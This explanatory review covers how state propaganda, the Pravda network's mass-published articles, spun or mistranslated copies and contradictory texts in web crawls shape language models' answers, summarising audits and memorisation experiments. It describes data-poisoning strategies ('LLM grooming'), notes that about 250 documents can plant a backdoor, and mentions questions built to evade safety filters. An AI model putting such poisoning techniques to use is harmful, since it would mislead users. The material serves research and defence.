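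After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that it is an autocracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

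The comparison with other state-controlled news is useful because it holds the subject roughly constant. But the experiment varied the number and kind of articles, not the number of copies of each, so it doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of training on more articles with the same slant. The new articles also came last in training, and later text tends to influence a model more. In ordinary training, where state articles are mixed in with other text, 6,400 of them might have much less effect.

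Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking each question in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China and chose the one originally in Chinese as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the party gave similar results.

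The last audit covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. The models in all these audits were out of date by publication, so the researchers reran the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and reported in Good Authority that the findings held.

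The audits of commercial models can't show that scripted news is the cause. Chinese web text may be more favorable to China for other reasons, and censorship both removes criticism and leaves more room for praise. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six together. They mostly measured the slant of answers, which is different from whether a model has learned a specific false claim, such as the wrong appeal deadline.

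A small supplementary study examined a more ordinary kind of official information, public health communication on 41 vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. Its results suggested that health authorities can also influence models, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. If so, publishing an accurate official notice in bulk could help it influence models too.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

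The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles that year. Its sites mostly collect material from pro-Kremlin sources and translate it in bulk. Nobody seems to have measured how often the translations change the meaning. A page can also be false without being a distorted copy, if it accurately translates a false claim.

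The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, used the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected strategy of flooding the web with articles so that language models will repeat them. The strategy can work only if the articles reach the models.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the whole Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can follow. But 40,000 pages would make up about 0.002% of a single crawl, and these were spread over several crawls.

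DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, could continue articles from several influence operations when given their opening sentences. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles were published.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures of the same article in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
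| A news site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Page shells without article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda articles | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |

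Repetition may explain the difference between the RT article and the Doppelgänger site. With seventeen captures of one article, a model trains on the same sentences repeatedly, while it may train on each of 10,000 different pages only once. But Meta filters and deduplicates its data, and it could have removed the Doppelgänger site altogether. The RT article may also have appeared on other sites, so the model may not have learned it from the 17 captures.

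The Glassbridge news pages load their article text only in the reader's browser, so Common Crawl misses it, as it probably missed the Spanish text on Virginia's health website. The press releases were in the page's HTML, so the crawler could collect them.

The failed tests don't rule out an effect, because a model can learn from pages it can't recite, and about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger phrase). DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for subjects with little other coverage, but testing it would require a newer open model.

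### Learned text and retrieved text

A Pravda article can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. If the article is in the training data, it slightly changes the model's parameters, and the effect remains after the original page disappears. If the chatbot can search the web, the search tool can find the article when a user asks a question and add text from it to the model's input. The model then uses that text to write the answer, without any change to its parameters.

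Retrieval and training also need different remedies. A company can immediately stop its chatbot from retrieving a site by blocking the domain. For harmful training text, the Llama 2 experiment changed a model's answers with a modest amount of extra training, so DFRLab's claim that the only fix is to train the whole model again is too strong as a claim about answers. But it is difficult to remove the influence of particular documents without damaging the rest of the model.

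A citation to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot found the page by search, not that the model trained on it. To test whether a model learned the text in training, a researcher has to turn search off or use a model without it, as DFRLab did. Dates also help, because the chatbot must have retrieved or guessed any details first published after the model's training data end.

### The dispute over grooming

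In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized the report for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

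In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda sites warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, but about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

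The citations came from narrow questions. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the citations. Another five, written to match very specific Pravda stories, produced 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably "data voids" (subjects on which reliable sources have published little) rather than deliberate grooming.

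The 5% and 33% figures cannot be compared directly, because the two tests used different chatbots, questions and ways of counting. Most of Alyukov and colleagues' questions were also narrow, so ordinary users may see a rate below 5%. But 13 questions are a small sample, even if each is asked many times.

Their evidence against grooming is less convincing than their evidence that the problem is rare. They argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But a flood of articles would probably have the most effect on subjects nobody else covers, so the pattern they found also fits grooming. They acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but think it unlikely here because the Pravda sites translate almost everything, including stories Western media cover widely.

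Neither figure measures what the models learned in training, because the chatbots could search the web. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The other 17 could have come from different websites, training data or wrong guesses, and the study provides no way to tell which.

Some developers already try to keep this material out of training. Bergmanis and colleagues, who built an open model for 34 European languages, removed the Pravda domains and other sites restricted under EU law. They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including accurate ones on the same subjects.

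Blocking domains has similar limits in search. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting results, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Language models that read the text did better, but the smaller ones often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

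## How much altered copies add to what a model memorises

A model reproduces a text more readily the more often the text appears in its training data. Counts of exact copies leave out the spun, injected and misread versions that deduplication lets through. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such versions add to memorisation by planting near-copies of made-up passages in a model's training text and comparing their effect with that of exact copies. The passages stand in for official texts, and the results concern memory for wording, which differs in important ways from belief.

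### The planted passages and the measure

Shilov and colleagues had Llama 2 write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and tossed a coin to decide whether to plant each one. They inserted each chosen passage at ten random places in one of 100 public-domain books, once verbatim and nine times in altered form. They then trained an existing model for one pass over the books, which total 8.8 million tokens. Most of the experiments used the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and the main one also used Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

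Memorisation was measured with a membership test, which tries to tell from a model's predictions whether a passage was in its training text. The main version divides the model's average loss per token on the passage by the loss of a second model that did not train on the books. A low ratio suggests that the first model trained on the passage. The test's score (AUC) is the chance that a planted passage gets a lower ratio than an unplanted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One exact copy gave a score of 0.61, and ten exact copies gave 0.96. One exact copy plus nine copies with 10 tokens changed in each gave 0.92.

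To express this in copies, they found the number of exact copies, ν, that would give the same score, and calculated

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of planted copies, here ten. Both parts of the fraction leave out the one copy that is always exact. In one run, the set with 10 changed tokens in each altered copy had the effect of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or 0.60. Each altered copy added 60% of what another exact copy would have added. The measure is useful because it hardly depends on the learning rate or the type of membership test, although the learning rate strongly affects how much a model memorizes overall.

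### What each kind of alteration keeps

The table pairs each alteration with the kind of copy it most resembles. The ranges for 10 and 50 replaced tokens cover all four models, and the other figures are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Most similar kind of copy | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | Fluent copy with one wrong word | 0.90 |
| 10 tokens replaced | Lightly spun copy | 0.60 to 0.65 |
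| 25 tokens replaced | Heavily spun copy | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| 50 tokens replaced | Copy with half its words swapped | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token chunks | Token-injected copy | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token chunks | Heavily injected copy | 0.70 |
| 10% of token pairs put in the opposite order | Scrambled copy | About 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Rewritten copy | 0.13 to 0.34 |

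Injection interferes least with a model's memorisation of the original. A copy with a stray word after every 20 words has only a one in three chance of matching the original under FineWeb's deduplication settings, yet it may add over 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Part of the effect comes from the undamaged chunks, since ρ was still 0.48 when Shilov and colleagues scattered the 20-token chunks separately through the books. The rest must come from the model linking chunks across the stray tokens. They suspect the model learns to ignore the insertions as noise, but they did not test this. They drew new random tokens for each copy, whereas a hacker repeats the same casino keywords, so a model might memorise the keywords too.

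Text misread straight across two columns also resembles injection, because each column's lines stay in order but alternate with lines from the other column. If each line is about ten tokens long, ρ might lie between 0.31, the value for scattered 10-token chunks, and 0.70, the value for ten tokens inserted between longer chunks.

How much a spun copy adds depends partly on how well the new words fit. With 25 of 100 tokens replaced, about the rate that The Best Spinner's manual advised, ρ was 0.40 when the new tokens were plausible in context and 0.29 when they were random. Tortured phrases such as "arbitrary timberland" probably fall in between, because they are unlikely but not random. If the effects keep adding up beyond the nine altered copies in the experiment, 100 such versions of a law would add as much to the model's memorisation of the original wording as 29 to 40 exact copies. Deduplication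 would have cut 100 exact copies to one but kept nearly all the spun versions.

Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change most of the wording, added little to memorisation. Three language models rewrote the passages, some more freely than others. GPT-4o's versions shared an average of 73 single tokens with the original and had a ρ of 0.34, while Llama 3's shared only 37 and had a ρ of 0.13. Replacing 15 tokens at random, which badly distorts the meaning, gave a ρ of 0.43, higher than any paraphrase. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory is mainly "syntactic", by which they mean that it depends on shared tokens and their order, and at most slightly on meaning.

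The paper's figures leave open the possibility that shared meaning also contributes to memorisation. GPT-4o's paraphrases had a higher ρ than passages with 25 random replacements (0.34 against 0.29), even though they shared fewer four-token sequences with the original (about 29 against 33). The overlap varied a lot from one paraphrase to another, so this is only a hint.

### Why imperfect copies still preserve the original

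A simple example helps explain how a model can memorise a text from damaged copies. Suppose a program makes ten copies of a 100-token notice and replaces ten tokens at random in each. On average, nine of the ten copies keep the original token at any given position, and the chance that five or fewer keep it is only 0.16%. Every copy contains errors, but taking the most common token at each position would usually recover the entire notice.

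With 25 replacements per copy, an average of 7.5 copies keep the original token at each position. With 50, only five do, but the other five mostly have different tokens there, so the original is usually still the most common. Training works similarly. Each copy makes its own next token slightly more probable in that context, so the correct token gets this increase repeatedly, while random errors spread it over many different tokens.

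By the same count, a wrong token that appears in all ten copies outnumbers the correct one. Shilov and colleagues did not test this case. In some runs they altered the same positions in every copy, but drew different replacement tokens each time.

### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues then looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a training corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already deleted documents that were more than 80% similar to another, measured by shared 13-word sequences, which removed almost half of the data. Many repeated passages remained because they were inside documents that otherwise differed.

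They picked 100 passages of 100 tokens that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word. They then searched 5% of the corpus for inexact copies and scaled up the counts. They measured the difference between two passages in edits, the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one passage into the other. On average, a passage had about 3,000 additional copies within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50.

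These near-copies affect memorization much as the made-up ones do. When Shilov and colleagues planted real near-copies from SlimPajama in the books, ρ was 0.71 for copies within 10 edits, 0.67 for 21 to 30 edits, and 0.32 for 41 to 50. At 0.71 each, the 3,000 closest copies would add as much as about 2,100 exact ones, twice the number of exact copies in the corpus. This estimate again assumes that the effects add up over far more copies than the experiment used.

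Few official texts are likely to have this many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues chose passages with many exact copies and did not expect randomly chosen ones to have many looser copies. Their examples include software licenses, book excerpts and Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow one template but differ in the name and a few details. *Train Once, Answer All* also found that many of the sequences its model could recite were licenses and other boilerplate. The commune articles could affect a model much as altered copies do, although they are not altered copies and each may be accurate about its own commune. They could strengthen the model's memory of the shared wording without making clear which details belong to which place. Towns that publish appeal notices from one template would create the same problem.

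The usual next step, cutting repeated runs of 50 tokens, removes many of the closest copies but leaves many of the others. For each passage, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits and about 6,000 within 30 edits shared no 50-token run with it. Copies this close have a ρ above 0.3. Cutting runs of 20 tokens would remove more copies but still leave thousands with 20 to 50 edits. It would also delete much more legitimate text, sometimes from the middle of a document.

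*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), a news report from Imperial College London, states that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. This is fair for light modification but misleading for rewording, since even the best paraphrases kept only about a third of the effect of an exact copy.

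### Memorized wording and believed facts

A high ρ does not mean that a model has learned what a text asserts. Shilov and colleagues generated some passages with a setting that makes a language model choose very unlikely words, which produced near-nonsense. The ρ values for these passages were almost the same as for sensible ones, although the nonsense made no claims for a model to learn.

The measure also averages over a whole passage, while a deadline can depend on one word. A copy of the official appeal rule that changes only "within 30 days of" to "30 days after" shares almost all its tokens with the original, so it would probably strengthen the model's memory of the surrounding notice about as much as an exact copy. But the test would not show whether the model was now more likely to produce "within" or "after". In the runs where all nine altered copies changed the same positions, the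 model was trained on the correct token at each of those positions only once, and ρ was still about as high as when the positions varied. A model could therefore memorise most of a law's wording and still be unreliable on the word that sets a deadline.

Recognizing a passage is also much easier than reciting it. After training on ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B completed only 4 of the 100 planted passages word for word when given the first half, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version completed 5. Near-copies made the completions more similar to the original than one exact copy alone did, but less similar than ten exact copies did.

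The experiments also don't settle what happens in much larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared documents by their gradients, the changes each document would make to a model's parameters during training. They took 1,000 educational web pages and altered each by changing 5% of the characters, deleting 5% of the words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating the page into Chinese, French or German with Google's software. In smaller models, a page's gradient was often no closer to its translation's gradient than to an unrelated English page's. In more capable models, the gradients of a page and its altered versions pointed in increasingly similar directions.

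This suggests that rewritten and translated copies may add more to what large models memorise than Shilov and colleagues found. They raise this possibility because their models were small and had finished their main training before the experiment. But similar gradients are only indirect evidence, and Gaber and colleagues, who measured knowledge of facts directly, found little transfer between languages even in a model with 7 billion parameters. Kazdan and colleagues also treat deleting random words as preserving a text's meaning, which may be true of most web pages, but deleting a "not" from a law would change what it means.

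If large models do treat altered copies as repeats, the copies waste training time that could have gone to other subjects. Kazdan and colleagues estimate how many independent documents a collection is worth as

n / (1 + s(n − 1)/K)

where *n* is the number of documents, *K* is the number of different meanings among them, and *s* runs from 0 for a model that responds only to wording to 1 for one that responds only to meaning. For 100 spun versions of a single law, K is 1. The versions are worth 100 documents if s is 0, about nine if s is 0.1, and just one if s is 1.

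Because training large models on altered copies was too expensive, one experiment used exact repeats in models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. When the documents came from a small pool, the smaller models predicted new text about as well as expected, while the larger ones did increasingly badly. The experiment supports the idea that repetition harms larger models more, but it doesn't measure the harm from spun or translated copies.

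### Why rewording helps a model answer questions

Rewording a text does little to help a model memorise its exact wording, but it can greatly affect whether the model can use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the other half.

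With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order.

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
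| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, in five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in different sentence orders | 96.6% |

To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read personal details from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the combination of details before it, such as the person's birth date and university. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't include those details. After training on varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly all the details as soon as the model had read the person's name.

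Paraphrases can have a weak effect in one experiment and a strong one in the other because the experiments measured different things. Shilov and colleagues measured how familiar the model had become with a particular sequence of tokens, and a paraphrase repeats little of that sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the model could supply a fact about a person in answer to a new question. A paraphrase repeats the link between the person and the fact in a different context, so the model can no longer rely on one fixed run of words. The two results are compatible if exact and lightly damaged copies mainly strengthen the model's memory of the wording, while reworded copies mainly strengthen its memory of the link.

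The failure with single biographies is probably more extreme than anything in a real web crawl. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when only some people had varied biographies, the model also answered questions about the others better. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. A model trained on many laws in many wordings may therefore answer questions about a law that appears only once.

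Studies with more natural text give a similar but less clear result. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about them in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also listed the facts in fact sheets. Models trained on the fact sheets memorised them quickly but improved the least at answering questions about the events, while models trained on the varied documents improved the most.

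There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, however, so each sheet was repeated much more often in training, and the study can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. The models also did better on multiple-choice questions about invented events they weren't trained on, so some of the gain must have come from learning what GPT-4o tends to invent.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models trained repeatedly on the same statement often gave answers that were roughly right but failed a stricter test. For an appeal deadline, such an answer could be "30 days" without saying that this is a limit and not a waiting period. The models' accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Training on 24 varied prompts about each fact cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

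Other work suggests that rewording has a smaller advantage in large-scale training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) added invented facts to the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. Exact repeats raised the probability the model gave the facts more than paraphrases did at first, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), paraphrasing helps more than repetition alone, but the benefit shrinks with larger batches, meaning that the model processes more text before each change to its parameters. Builders of large models use large batches, so their models may gain less from paraphrases than the small experiments imply.

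### Copies that model builders reword on purpose

Several teams, including the Ling team, have language models rewrite web pages to make more training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested two of the same styles, Wikipedia-like prose and questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared many combinations of instructions, rewriting models and source pages, and used the best to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained more from rewritten text than one with 1 billion, so the practice may become more valuable as models improve.

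Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting especially for rare but important information, which would include many official notices. They point out that the rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts, so it can turn one correct notice into several versions that make the deadline easier for a model to recall. But, as with the Ling team's rewrites, an error in the source would probably carry over. If the crawl supplied the page that says "30 days after the notice", the rewriter could produce an encyclopedia entry, a summary and a set of questions and answers that all repeat the wrong instruction to wait. These versions would share too little wording for deduplication to match them, and would have the variety that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions.

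## What a model learns when copies contradict the original

To find out which deadline a model will give when copies of a notice disagree, a researcher has to train models on text that answers the same question both correctly and incorrectly, because the memorization measure ρ doesn't show this.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what models learn from contradictory text by using mathematics problems, because a program can check every answer. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an error. The two versions had the same format and style, so the models could not use spelling or tone to tell them apart. In the main experiment, Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters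 from scratch.

In one version of the training text, the errors were random. A solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and nothing in the problem predicted that mistake. In the other, the errors were consistent, so every solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

### Why comparing two answers is misleading

Researchers usually test such models by measuring pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the model gives the right answer a higher score than a single wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this measure exaggerates the model's preference for truth when an error can take many forms.

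Suppose that half of the pages about an appeal give the correct deadline of 30 days, and the other half are split equally among ten wrong numbers. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives "30" a probability of 50% and each wrong number 5%. The right answer is ten times as likely as any wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100%. But the model has no preference for the truth, since it gives the right answer only as often as the pages do.

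Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N)]

In the appeal example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. Each mathematics problem also appeared once correctly and once incorrectly, so 50% is the neutral value regardless of how many wrong answers are possible. Problems with random errors had an average of 12 possible wrong answers each.

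| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share against the one wrong answer in the training text | Random errors: correct share | Consistent rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the models modestly favored right answers over random errors. The correct share was 9 points above neutral, and the two other measures were 28 and 37 points above it.

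Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest gave only 64.1% of the probability to right answers, compared with 99.7% for the largest. In a second experiment, each problem appeared either always correctly or always incorrectly. The correct share at 86 million parameters was almost the same (59.4%), and the preference for correct answers was already present at 12 million (57.6%).

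When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, no model gave the correct solution more probability than the false one on most problems. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems whose correct and false solutions had the same length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

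*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tested conflicts between facts in a similar way. It reports that GPT-2 XL, after further training on pairs of conflicting facts, gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for facts that had no conflicting version. Three other models also split their probability almost evenly.

But it matters to chatbot users whether the wrong answers vary. If they do, the right answer can remain the most probable one, as with memorized wording, even if the model has no preference for the truth. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, while those trained with a consistent false rule got 35.5%.

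### When the model can predict the error

Some errors vary in a way that a model can learn. A translation program might render "within" correctly before a date but wrongly before a number of days. Krestnikov built a mathematical version in which the wrong answer to a multiplication differed from the right one by one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which one.

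These models were much larger, and Krestnikov tested them on new problems. The shares of correct answers for random and predictable errors are measured against the same set of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers per problem.

| Type of error | 418 million parameters | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
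| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, a pattern that is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. When the choice depended on every number in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the share was about the same as for random errors.

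When compared with only the wrong answer that the false pattern predicts, the right answer still gets 64% to 72%. At 474 million parameters, the right answer has very roughly 43% of the probability, the predicted wrong answer 24%, and all the other wrong answers together 33%, so a share of 43% doesn't mean that the model prefers a false answer. The model may have moved towards the false pattern, or it may just be less sure of the right answer. Krestnikov could not tell which, partly because the experiments with random and predictable errors used different problems.

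### When errors outnumber right answers

A single mistranslation can appear on more pages than the official sentence. Krestnikov tested this kind of imbalance with the smallest model by varying the proportion of problems that followed the false rule. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

When 60% of the training problems used the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. That share rose to 85% when 70% of the problems used the false rule, and to 90% when 80% did. A model that reproduced a 60–40 split exactly on every problem would prefer the false answer in every pair, so these results don't show that the model exaggerates the majority.

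Random errors need a much larger majority to outweigh the right answer. In another experiment, Krestnikov gave 86-million-parameter models one right answer and up to four different random errors for each problem.

| Wrong answers for each right one | Neutral share | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

With four wrong answers, 64% of the probability goes to errors and 36% to the right answer. Even if the four errors in the training text got all of that 64%, they would average only 16% each, so the right answer would usually still be the most probable. Suppose one page has the correct appeal deadline and four others have mistakes. These results suggest that the model will probably still give the right deadline if the four mistakes all differ, but will probably give the wrong one if they are all the same.

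### A test on Wikipedia and some withdrawn claims

Krestnikov also tried the experiment on ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. In one test, a program replaced names consistently, so that "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs, so they had no preference for the truth here either.

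In the other version, the program replaced each name with a random one of the same type. The models gave the true paragraph a higher probability in about 70% of pairs, but this is almost no evidence of a bias toward truth. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allowed so many false paragraphs that a model with no such bias would still favor the true one in nearly every pair. Krestnikov tried to calculate the share of probability that models gave the correct name in paragraphs with only one name, which had about 2,800 possible replacements. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text gave the correct name only 5.6%. The measure works for mathematics problems with a few wrong answers but not for most ordinary writing.

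In the current paper, Krestnikov also withdraws some claims from the first version. The original theory was that a model compresses its training text, so it should reject a complicated set of errors more strongly than a simple one. The main evidence was an experiment in which pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the errors followed two false rules instead of one. But the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent improvement came from splitting the wrong answers between two rules. Krestnikov also no longer claims that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors, or that consistent errors do better than the truth.

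One consistent error doesn't fit the general pattern. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The exception matters for official texts because a mistranslated notice can also be faithful except for one wrong phrase. In problems that included steps for checking a result against other tasks, models also preferred the right answer to a consistent error in 60% to 71% of pairs, though Krestnikov did not calculate the correct share. A notice that gives both the rule and a worked example with dates might offer a similar check.

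### Which altered copies contain random errors

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with spun, translated or injected official texts. The table is therefore inferred from how each kind of copy is made.

| Kind of copy | What varies between copies | Closest type of error | Likely effect on the appeal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spun | The synonym, chosen again for each version | Mostly random | The official wording remains the most probable |
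| Translated by the same program | Little, if the source wording is the same | Consistent or predictable | The false deadline wins if it is on more pages |
| Translated by different programs | The wording, and sometimes the mistake | Between random and consistent | Depends on how many programs make the same mistake |
| Token-injected | The position of the stray words, and sometimes the words | Random, but usually with no rival answer | Little, unless the injected text includes another number |

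Spinning software chooses synonyms from a fixed dictionary, so its substitutions aren't completely random. Phrases such as "counterfeit consciousness" recur in many papers. If a term has only one or two listed synonyms, the software may produce nearly the same error every time. Injected casino keywords can also be the same on many pages.

Translation is the greater concern because one program can apply the same mistake to thousands of different notices. Deduplication usually won't remove these translations, because the notices differ. A model could learn "30 days after" as a general pattern, much as Krestnikov's models learned a false rule from many different problems. If the mistake occurs only in text translated from one language, the model may learn to associate it with such text.

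### Facts a model already knows and conflicts on the real web

Krestnikov's models began with no knowledge. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead took existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on true and false answers to 52 well-known questions. Each question had one plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

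When 10% of the training examples were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the examples were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or all of them were. Many of the remaining answers matched neither version. A model's preference often barely moved for a long period, then changed suddenly.

Existing knowledge probably protected these models somewhat, since they still chose the false answer less than a third of the time with equal amounts of true and false text. But most models will have seen the capital of France many thousands of times and a town's appeal deadline only rarely, if ever. A model that starts with no knowledge may be a better comparison for the deadline.

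Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, studied disagreements that already existed on the web. They searched pages that a quality filter had rejected and found conflicting accounts of the same fact, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 as Mother Teresa's birth date. They kept a conflict only if outside sources supported both accounts. They then asked 32 models 1,094 questions without letting them search the web.

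The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for most of the rest. Models gave both more often when the less common account appeared in more documents. They more often gave only one when that account was much more common. On questions about government and civic affairs, the models gave both accounts 12.0% of the time on average.

This pattern is consistent with a model's answer depending on how often each version appears. But Pan and colleagues counted documents in one public collection, not in the text that trained each model, so they found an association but did not establish a cause. Their questions also treat both accounts as acceptable, whereas a model asked about an appeal deadline has to choose the official version even if it recalls both.

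### How many bad copies matter

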